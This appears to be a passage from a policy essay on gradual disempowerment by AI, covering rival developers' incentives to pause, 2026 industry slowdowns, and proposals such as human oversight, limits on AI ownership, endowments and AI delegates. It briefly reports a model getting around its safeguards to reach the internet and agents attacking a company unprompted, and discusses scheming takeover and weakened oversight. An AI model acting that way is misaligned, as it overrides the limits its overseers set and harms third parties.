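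Davidson himself gives reasons why repairs might not keep up. Alignment could become harder as AI grew more capable, and it might be very difficult to work out what a person would want on reflection. Companies might also spend a shrinking share of their resources on alignment if customers didn't care about it. AI could therefore stay half-aligned, but only if these obstacles persisted despite an enormous supply of cheap research. That is possible, but it's a strong assumption for a scenario that may take decades.

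### What the probabilities count

The stated probabilities look further apart than they may be, because they refer to different events.

| Who gave it | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Critch | 50% | After developing human-level AI, people gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction |
| Davidson | 10 times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment | All humans lose power even though researchers have solved alignment |
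| A commenter under the paper's announcement | About 40% | Something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy |
| The same commenter | About 10% | Scheming AI takes over directly, despite precautions |

Davidson gave no absolute figure, but if the outcomes he compares can't happen together, his comparison limits the probability that everyone loses power despite aligned AI to about 9%. At that limit, the other outcomes would account for the remaining 91%. If he thought the others had a combined probability of 30%, this one would have a probability of 3%.

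Critch's 50% doesn't directly contradict this. He doesn't require AI to be perfectly aligned, and Davidson would count some of the futures Critch fears as catastrophes caused by misalignment. They probably still disagree, since Critch expects competition to do much more damage. The commenter's 40% could consist almost entirely of futures in which a few people keep power, so it offers little support for the claim that everyone will lose it. All these figures are personal judgements, with no calculation that someone else could check.

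Given his doubts, Davidson would leave most work on gradual disempowerment until later. A slow process gives people time to understand it, and they could use powerful AI to help them respond. A coup or a sudden takeover might leave no such opportunity. But his advice works only if the AI that people consult is truthful about the problem and they still have enough influence to act on what it tells them.

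## Whether rivals could agree to stop

Davidson's advice to wait also assumes that rivals could still agree to hold back once they saw the danger. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he thinks this would be easy because only a few governments and companies would have to agree. He calls their situation "very likely an iterated prisoners dilemma", meaning that the same rivals repeatedly face the temptation to cheat, and each can punish the others later if they do.

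### Rivals who meet again

The two delivery companies got 3 each if both kept humans in charge and 2 each if both delegated to AI. If only one delegated, it got 5 and the other got 0. Now suppose they choose every year. Each promises to keep humans in charge as long as the other does, and to delegate forever if the other ever delegates.

Let δ be the value of a point next year compared with a point now. A company that keeps its promise gets 3 every year, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A company that cheats gets 5 this year and 2 every year afterwards. Keeping the promise is at least as good if

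3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 2/3.

Most companies are at least that patient. But δ also reflects the chance that there will be no next year, so a company close to bankruptcy has little reason to keep its word. If both companies know which year will be the last, neither has a reason to hold back that year. Cheating the year before then can't be punished, so neither has a reason to hold back then either, and so on back to the first year. Even with δ above two thirds, both companies could keep delegating every year, since neither gains by being the only one to stop.

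The table shows how patient the companies must be in harder cases, assuming that a cheater who wins a permanent lead gets 5 every year from then on.

| What happens after a company cheats | Lowest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| Its rival notices within a year | 0.67 |
| Its rival notices after four years | 0.90 |
| Its rival notices within a year, but the cheater has a 20% chance of a permanent lead | 0.83 |
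| The same, but the chance is one in three or more | None |

Rivals who are patient enough can keep an agreement even if they are slow to detect cheating, but not if cheating offers a good enough chance of a permanent lead. A delivery company could hardly hope for such a lead, but a company whose AI designs the next, better AI might.

An agreement among more rivals is also more fragile. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping its promise for a year, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% with two companies and 36% with 20. If one of the 20 cheats, carrying out the threat also hurts the 19 that kept their word, so they may prefer to ignore the cheating.

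### Ozone and climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is probably the most successful agreement of this kind. It restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that damage the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out almost 99% of the substances the protocol covers.

The Montreal Protocol was unusually cheap to comply with. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion even if the country had acted alone, so the United States did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Countries that stayed out lost the right to trade in CFCs with members, and from the early 1990s a fund helped poorer countries pay for substitutes.

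Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists who sample the air reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where the authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. The treaty survived years of cheating, partly because nobody could gain a permanent lead by making cheap insulating foam with CFC-11.

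Climate policy has been less successful, although countries can estimate one another's emissions fairly well from fuel statistics. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets only for richer countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, but each sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Global emissions from fossil fuels reached a record in 2024. Countries have made more progress where cutting emissions became cheaper, as when the price of solar panels fell by around 90% in the 2010s.

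| | Cost of restraint | Who has to hold back | Detecting cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low, because substitutes existed | A few dozen producers and their governments | Possible from air samples, but slow |
| Greenhouse gases | High, because most energy came from fossil fuels | Nearly every country and industry | Fairly easy for fuel burning |
| Training more capable AI | High for a company that stops alone | A small number of developers, mainly American and Chinese | Hard without inspectors |
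| Replacing people with existing AI | Different for every employer | Millions of employers | Easy to see who leaves, hard to see who decides |

Restricting the development of AI is a different problem from restricting its use. Governments ended the use of CFCs by restricting the companies that made them, without persuading everyone who owned a refrigerator. They could similarly restrict a few AI developers instead of millions of employers. This would slow the development of AI that can do more human work, but an insurance company could still replace its claims staff with the AI it already had.

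### The AI companies' record in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a promise to hold back even if its rivals did not, as one would expect from the payoff table. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A company can still offer to stop if the others do. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company that expected to slow down or temporarily pause if its closest rivals did so "in a verifiable manner". But an agreement to stop may break competition law, which restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to keep prices high. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) warns that the law may deter AI companies from working together on safety even when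 doing so would clearly do good. The Lawfare article describes a joint pause as the hardest case.

Some people inside the race therefore asked governments to step in. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. In September *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported a similar appeal from OpenAI.

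Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the employees' phrase that month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
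2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments where the law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which didn't depend on anyone else. Amodei considers that step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares it to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the repeated game, such evaluators would let rivals notice cheating sooner. OpenAI promised to match the commitment. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

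In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both companies for letting evaluators in but says they haven't granted the full access they promised, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. That problem would get worse if the evaluators had to convince a competitor, or China, that a company was keeping its word.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards.

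On 29 September six technology companies, including both of these, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls and outside auditors, but it's voluntary and no court can enforce it. The United States and China also agreed that month to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel might help prevent a crisis, but it wouldn't show either government what the other was training. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare ways of checking this.

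Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stronger agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting both dangerous research and the size of AI training runs. They make verification central because the parties don't trust each other. Anthropic, by contrast, has argued that democracies must stay ahead of China and avoid helping it catch up. Amodei wants coordination with China while the United States keeps restricting China's access to advanced chips. Both aims may be reasonable, but a government trying to preserve its lead will have trouble persuading the other side that it wants to slow down.

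### Two announcements on one day

On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had postponed pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities, for its next model from November until at least January. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using a new leading model for research on improving later ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because he fears that authoritarian states would develop advanced AI first.

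The delay was at least six weeks. Amodei calls this very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He says they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for some of the lost time. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

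A few hours later OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argue that companies should show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company calculated its published scores with internal software, so outsiders can't check them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

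### How strong the trap looks

The companies' requests for outside enforcement are good evidence of a trap. OpenAI complained of having to hold back without knowing what its rivals were doing, and Amodei called for binding laws because voluntary action wasn't enough. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days, less than a quarter as long, and Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A company that could safely slow down alone would have less need for a law, though it might still want one for other reasons, such as burdening less prepared competitors.

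On the other hand, two leading competitors did hold back in the same year without a law forcing them to. The payoff table gives a company nothing for holding back alone, which is clearly too pessimistic for a delay of a few weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the price had dipped below its initial level the week before, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

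Restraint may also bring rewards that the table leaves out. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Mowshowitz points out that it also encourages everyone to race towards more powerful AI, and doubts that the standards at the top are high enough.

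Suppose these rewards raise the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 2.5. A company whose rival goes ahead now does better by holding back, since 2.5 is more than 2. But a company whose rival holds back still does better by going ahead, since 5 is more than 3. So one company will probably hold back while the other overtakes it. Events in 2026 look a little like this, with one company pausing in September and another delaying from November, instead of both stopping together.

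This record is also only partly relevant to gradual disempowerment, because the companies slowed down mainly to protect their models from theft and keep them under control. None of them stopped selling AI that replaces people at work, and the pauses did not restrict customers who wanted to use it.

### Waiting or acting early

Davidson accepts that competition can push companies and states towards harmful choices, but he thinks aligned AI, formal authority and human wealth would together be stronger than that pressure. He argues that governments can regulate companies, that truthful AI could help rivals reach an agreement, and that if everyone were about to lose everything, they would have an enormous incentive to prevent it. In the worst case, he suggests, leaders could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed, and take control of the winnings later.

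The bunker would save very few people, and it would work only if the systems still obeyed their owners after the competition ended. Davidson's point about numbers is stronger, because a small group of developers and two leading states is much closer to the ozone case than to the climate case. But in the repeated game, the most important difference from ozone is that a country that secretly trained better AI might gain a permanent lead.

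Amodei gives another argument for waiting. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so researchers would have learned little from more time to study them. He thinks slowing down would be more useful now, because current models show what can go wrong. Research on societies that depend on AI might similarly become easier once more of them exist.

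Kulveit and colleagues reply that the process could weaken people's ability to correct it, and that people might not recognise the harm in time. Unlike a coup, a country's shift from using AI advisers to being unable to manage without them doesn't happen on a particular day. OpenAI paused after an incident its staff could identify, but a minister who accepts slightly more of her software's recommendations each year may never see such an incident.

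Kulveit and colleagues also warn that restraint is much less effective if only some countries adopt it. The countries that gave up the most human influence might then have the strongest economies and less reason to join later. If that is right, an agreement becomes harder to reach the longer rivals wait, and the small number of actors Davidson describes would not be enough to secure one.

Politicians may put off acting even when they understand the problem. Suppose a pensions department could spend $20 million a year to keep enough trained staff to make payments by hand. Each year there is a 1% chance that it will have to switch off its software, which would cost the country $5 billion if no one could take over. The staff are worth keeping, because they prevent an average loss of $50 million a year. But a minister who serves for four years has only about a 4% chance of needing them, and she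 could spend the $20 million on something voters would notice.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that such choices would reinforce themselves, because each visible emergency takes money and analysts away from prevention. Specialists in long-term risks leave because they aren't allowed to finish their work, and eventually the institution has nobody who could judge whether to take decisions back from AI. In the paper's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as ways for people to contest decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years but don't prevent it. These figures depend on the assumptions of a single researcher's model, so they can't be used to predict when this would happen.

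Emergencies can also lead to long-term planning. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government spent over four decades building dams and storm barriers. But Dutch voters could see what the next flood might do. People may get better services while they slowly lose influence, which could make the danger harder to see.

### What could be undone

A change is irreversible if the people who want to undo it will never again be able to. Most changes can be undone, so the important questions are how much that would cost, how long it would take and who would have to agree. A firm can usually replace its chatbot within months. No one can reliably recall an AI model whose weights, the numbers that make it work, are free to download, because anyone may have kept a copy.

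Lost skills are somewhere between the two, and the loss can start quickly. A 2025 study followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who used AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before they began using it, they found at least one growth of a type that can become cancer in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22% of the examinations they carried out without AI. The study can't rule out other causes, such as changes in their patients or workload. The doctors also still had most of their skill and could presumably practise without AI again.

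A skill can be harder for an organisation to recover after the people who had it have left. In the 2000s the United States wanted to renew some of its nuclear warheads and found that it no longer knew how to make a material codenamed Fogbank. It had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers worked out the process again, but the problem delayed the programme by a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost. That was a small setback for a superpower that still had plenty of other engineers. A country that had automated all its engineering might have nobody to work on such a problem.

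Legal rights are hard to take away because those who hold them resist. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament agreed to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending, and gave the people they had enslaved nothing. If a law let AI systems own property, a later parliament could repeal it, but by then the systems and the companies that ran them might be able to pay for a powerful campaign against repeal. Never granting those rights would be much easier. Disbanding an army of machines could be even harder than repealing property rights, because a government would need the consent of whoever commanded the machines.

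The same step can also become harder to undo the more often people take it. If a department replaces 90 of its 100 clerks with software, the last ten can train new clerks. Replacing those ten saves only a ninth as much as replacing the first 90, but afterwards nobody in the department can teach the work.

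## What has been proposed to keep people's influence

A law could make the pensions department keep its last ten clerks. The department has no foreign competitor, so the law would work even if other countries let their clerks go. It would also give the minister a real choice about whether to switch off the software. But pensioners would depend on parliament's willingness to pay for the clerks every year.

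Other proposals raise the same questions of whether the measure would last if rivals didn't adopt it, whether it would make people depend more on another institution, and whether it would preserve influence or only income. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. Such limits usually mean giving up something valuable, and the more valuable it is, the harder companies and states will try to get around them.

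### A person who can say no

The most common proposal is to have a person oversee what AI does. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes this as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa require some human involvement in automated decisions, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets more specific requirements.

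*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps judges. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. But the article doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Its strictest check applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this check if it considers it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a state can use force against people.

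None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but legislators gave businesses more time because many of the technical standards were unfinished, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

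The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell AI in the EU, so a rival can't escape it there by moving abroad. But a company could still comply with the human oversight requirements in name only. If an insurer's AI settles 10,000 claims a day, the insurer needs about 240 reviewers working seven hours a day to spend ten minutes on each claim, but only four to spend ten seconds. Either way, the insurer could truthfully say that a person had looked at every claim. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* notes that ordinary compliance tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective.

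### Whether reviewers correct the machine

People don't always follow an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a laboratory study in which people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another study, judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that judges in Kentucky adjusted their decisions to a risk tool, then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

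These figures don't show whether the reviewers improved the decisions. Suppose software gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer overrides 20 of the 100. If she picks them at random, she will on average correct 2 mistakes and create 18, leaving 26 wrong decisions. If her overrides include all 10 mistakes, she also reverses 10 correct decisions, so 10 are still wrong. She improves on the software only if more than half of her overrides are right.

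Many reviewers seem to fall short of this. In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen asked people to make predictions about defendants. *Man and machine* reports that people who saw an algorithm's recommendations did better than those who didn't, but much worse than the algorithm alone. However, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports no gain in accuracy from the same experiment. Both papers report that the advice affected racial groups unequally. In another study, dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

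Prejudice can also influence when people override an algorithm. *Man and machine* cites research by Stevenson and Doleac in which a convict's race helped predict when judges would depart from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and Black convicts received longer sentences. But it also cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm. The power to override therefore gives influence to the reviewer, who may use it well or badly. The public gains influence only if voters or their representatives set the standards the reviewer applies.

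The evidence on oversight is thinnest for AI agents at work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments use artificial checking tasks. Agents are harder to supervise than a risk score because they take many steps quickly and ask for permission repeatedly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers, for instance, may assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

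Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight weakens the person who does it. They take up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared she is when it fails. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, followed cancer specialists for a year and found that AI improved their performance while eroding the expertise behind it. Developers also train AI on human feedback, so if tired reviewers approve bad work, the next system may learn from their approval.

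Mitchell proposes "strategic friction", which means making people stop and think at chosen points. She told CBS News that technology companies usually try to remove friction, but that some friction can help people notice problems they would otherwise miss. Her paper also recommends rotating reviewers, teaching them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that keeps up their skills.

The insurer could apply this by having people settle 5% of claims before they see the AI's answer. At ten minutes a claim, that would take about 12 reviewers instead of 240. It could also plant known mistakes among the other claims to see how many the reviewers catch, much as airport software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. These checks would test whether oversight works, which a count of approvals can't do. But the insurer would have to pay for them, so without a rule for all insurers, a cheaper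 competitor could drive it out of business. Staff who found a serious fault would also need the authority to stop a profitable system.

### Keeping property in human hands

Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny personhood to things such as animals or natural features. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by preventing an AI system from owning land, money or intellectual property, and from serving as a company's director or manager. Anything the system earned would belong to the people or organisations responsible for it.

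That last phrase doesn't cover every organisation, because some, such as the Carlsberg Foundation, have no human owner. Ohio's ban on AI directors would put a person on the board, but that person might only sign documents.

Suppose an AI system runs a trading company, and a man agrees to be its owner and director for $50,000 a year. He signs a contract to follow the system's recommendations and loses his fee if he refuses. On paper he owns everything, but the ban on AI ownership still has some force, because he could dismiss the AI and keep the company's money, and a court might well take his side. The company's founders could make it harder for him to do this by dividing the shares among 1,000 such people, or among a chain of companies in different countries.

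Laws against money laundering are already meant to identify the person who really controls a company, but they rely on there being one. In the EU, a company that can't identify such a person names a senior manager instead, so the register would list a manager even if no person controlled the company. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to it. A better test would be whether the registered owner could sell the company, spend its money or change its instructions without anyone else's permission.

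A ban in one state is also easy to avoid. American states generally let companies from other states operate within their borders, so one permissive state could become a home for AI-run firms. A national law would be stronger, though foreign firms could still compete. Either kind of law would depend on courts to recognise a sham.

Even a perfect ban would only preserve people's ability to take back control, since real owners may also leave every decision to their AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson would also want a person to ultimately own any AI-run company, unless there is strong evidence that its AI is deeply aligned.

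### Taxing AI and paying people

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a list of options for governments that included taxes on computing power and on tokens, the fragments of text by which companies measure and price the use of language models. In April 2026 OpenAI, another AI company, proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. Britain's investment minister, Jason Stockwood, said in January 2026 that people in government were talking about a basic income for workers in industries that AI disrupts, though it wasn't government policy.

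A tax on AI profits works badly if other countries don't adopt it, because companies can report their profits elsewhere. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinational companies. In January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American. A tax on tokens could be harder to avoid if the customer's country collected it, wherever the computers were. But it would raise costs for that country's exporters, whose foreign rivals might not have to pay it.

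One commenter on Davidson's notes expected machine income to be about as hard to tax as company income, because machines could combine into one legal organisation and blur the line between consumption and investment. For example, if an AI-run firm bought computers for purposes no person wanted, it could still record the purchase as a business expense.

### A yearly payment or an endowment

Davidson sketches a way to reduce the leverage that a state gains over people who live on its payments. The state would tax AI and give everyone some of the money, but people would be legally required to invest it and could spend only the yearly return. He thinks they would then have an income that didn't depend on the state redistributing money every year.

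Suppose a government wants everyone to have $20,000 a year. It could pay that sum out of taxes. Or, if investments earn 4% a year after inflation, it could give each person an endowment of $500,000. Saving $20,000 a year for each person would build the endowment in n years, where

20,000 × (1.04^n − 1) / 0.04 = 500,000, so 1.04^n = 2 and n ≈ 18.

People would need another income while they waited. If AI raised returns to 20%, an endowment of $100,000 would be enough, and the government could build it in about four years.

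The two arrangements give people the same income, but different people can take it away.

| Who could reduce the income | Yearly payment of $20,000 | Endowment of $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Can cut it in a budget, or let 3% inflation halve its value in about 24 years | Can tax the returns or pass a law to seize the capital |
| Company managers | No direct power over it | Can issue shares to others or keep profits inside the company |
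| Investors | No direct power over it | Can push down the value of the shares by selling |
| Foreign governments | No direct power over it | Can tax or seize investments in their countries |
| Recipients | Can borrow against it if lenders allow | Can campaign for permission to sell |

An endowment is harder to take in one respect, because its owners can defend their property in court. But Argentina's government took over the country's private pension accounts in 2008, and Hungary's pressed almost all of its three million savers to return to the state system in 2010 and 2011. A legislature could also tax returns at 50% without touching the capital, which would cut the income to $10,000, just as halving the payment would. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of its oil fund, but the governor could still halve the dividend. So an endowment makes people less dependent on the annual budget,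 but they still depend on courts and tax law, and they start to depend on company managers.

The ban on selling may be hard to keep. During the pandemic, Chile's Congress let people withdraw from their compulsory pension savings three times, and they took out roughly $50 billion. Such withdrawals help people in an emergency, but anyone who empties an endowment loses the income for good. If most people sold to a few rich buyers, the country would soon need yearly payments again.

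Alaska Natives have kept a similar ban on selling shares for much longer. In 1971 Congress settled their land claims by giving them land, nearly $1 billion and shares in new Native corporations. Shareholders couldn't sell their shares for 20 years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. Shareholders elect the corporations' boards, so they have some influence as well as any dividends.

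Davidson's sketch doesn't specify who would vote the shares. If people put their endowments into ordinary investment funds, fund managers would cast most of the votes. The public could then own half the economy but have little say in how companies used AI. Letting people vote their shares themselves would help only if they had time to understand the choices, or advisers they could trust.

The US government has already started something like a very small endowment. It is giving each child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 in an account invested in American shares. Families generally can't withdraw the money before the child turns 18. If it earned 4% a year after inflation, the $1,000 would grow to about $2,000 by then, enough to provide $80 a year.

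Any scheme that pays each person the same amount also depends on who counts as a person. A commenter on Davidson's notes imagined barely viable embryos with AI minds legally attached to them, so that whoever controlled them could claim more payments. That is far-fetched, but a legislature that recognised AI systems as people could reduce each human's payment without cutting the total budget.

Kulveit and colleagues also suggest using AI taxes to subsidise human work in important fields. Suppose a trainee engineer costs $25 an hour and an AI system does the same work for $15. A subsidy of $10 an hour, or $18,000 for a year of 1,800 hours, would make it worthwhile to employ her. That is less than the $20,000 payment, and she learns a skill that the country might need if the AI failed. But if the AI's price fell to $1 an hour, the subsidy would rise to about $43,000 a year. It might still be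 worth preserving the skill, but perhaps by subsidising only a few thousand engineers.

### Delegates and faster democracy

Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent a person's interests faithfully and keep up with faster institutions. A tenant's delegate could read a draft housing law overnight, work out how it would affect her rent and send an objection to her representative. Competition is less of an obstacle to delegates than to most proposals, because a person who has one gains an advantage whether or not others do.

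AI delegates would have to know what their clients want. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model answer survey questions as each person would. Its answers matched theirs about 69% of the time. When asked again two weeks later, the people gave the same answers about 81% of the time, so the model was roughly 85% as accurate as they were. But these were standard survey questions, and a delegate would have to judge new laws on which its client had no opinion yet.

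Small errors matter less if they cancel out. Suppose 52% of voters oppose a law, and delegates misread 10% of the people on each side. They report 51.6% opposition, so the law still fails. If they misread 10% of the opponents but none of the supporters, they report only 46.8% opposition, and the law passes. A few companies would probably supply the models for most delegates, so errors in the same direction are a serious danger. People would rely on those companies to protect them from other powerful institutions.

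Early trials suggest that delegates would also serve some people better than others. Anthropic had copies of its Claude models buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees, and the agents made 186 deals. Employees represented by a stronger model tended to get better prices, but those with a weaker one didn't seem to notice the disadvantage. In a simulated market that Microsoft researchers built in 2025, AI shoppers tended to accept the first offer they received, which rewarded fast sellers over good ones. Both trials covered only buying and selling. Political bargaining would be harder to judge because there are no prices to compare.

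Delegates for rival countries might struggle to trust one another. Davidson points out that one AI might have to inspect another's training data and code to be sure the other would keep a promise. Each country could refuse to let the other's AI do this until it had inspected that AI in the same way.

Some governments have tried to make democracy faster without delegating votes to AI. In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people about fraudulent online advertisements. About 450 people then discussed remedies in an online assembly, and by July parliament had passed an anti-fraud law that put new duties on advertising platforms. The assembly gave ordinary people a say, though officials chose the subject and legislators could ignore the advice.

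AI can help such groups find common ground. Google DeepMind researchers published experiments in 2024 with more than 5,000 people in Britain. An AI system read a group's opinions and drafted a statement for its members to endorse. People preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. A government could use such a system to consult people more often. But whoever controlled the software could favour statements that suited them, so members would need to be able to reject a draft and write their own.

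Kulveit and colleagues don't think more direct democracy is enough. It would give people more power over the state, but it would also make the state more vulnerable if AI had changed what people believed.

### A duty of loyalty

Legislators could hold companies that sell AI advisers to the duty of loyalty that trustees have, which would require them to put their users' interests first. A company would break this duty if, for example, its adviser steered a user towards a loan because the lender had paid for the recommendation. The duty would protect users' influence as well as their income, because people need honest advice to know when to object.

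In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a narrow version of this duty, which would have required brokers and investment advisers to remove or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that guides investors. Companies objected that the rule was too broad, and the commission withdrew it in June 2025. Because the rule never took effect, there is no record of whether it would have improved the advice investors receive.

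A company that voluntarily accepted a duty of loyalty might lose customers to a more flattering competitor, so the duty would have to cover its competitors too. Courts would also need a way to detect disloyalty. One bad recommendation could be an honest mistake, but investigators could ask an adviser the same question 1,000 times, changing only which lender was paying. It would be much harder to prove that an adviser had gradually made its users more dependent on it.

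### What research on whole systems would have to produce

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They also find no compelling description of a society in which very capable AI does most of the work and people keep meaningful influence. They call for research on "ecosystem alignment", or how people and many AI systems could live under institutions that keep serving human values. In 2025 another group proposed a similar programme, "full-stack alignment", which aims to align AI and the institutions that shape it at the same time.

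Economists have already found some ways that rules can make a system serve people whatever its members intend. In one kind of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If a painting is worth $500 to a woman, she does best to bid exactly $500. A lower bid could lose her the painting at a price she would have accepted, and a higher one could make her overpay. This is true whether her rivals are people or machines, and whether or not the seller cares about her.

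Research on whole systems would need a comparable result about influence, identifying rules under which an institution keeps responding to people who have nothing to offer it. The auction can't do this, because a bidder with no money wins nothing. An election gives people a vote whatever they contribute, but someone has to carry out the result. The research would therefore also have to explain why the courts, soldiers and machines that enforce the rules would keep doing so, and what would happen if some stopped.

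It would also need a way to distinguish what people want from what an institution has persuaded them to want. The rules would have to survive competition from institutions that grew faster by ignoring people.

A town could test a small part of this by letting residents in a randomly chosen half of its districts set priorities for the software that schedules road repairs, then measuring how closely the repairs followed their wishes. It could repeat the test several years later, after the engineers who used to plan the repairs had left. If residents' wishes had less effect the second time, researchers could bring back some of the engineers, or give residents a delegate, and see whether either change restored residents' influence. Nobody could safely run such an experiment on an army, so researchers would need a theory good enough to show, before a government gave up its soldiers, which safeguards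 would hold.
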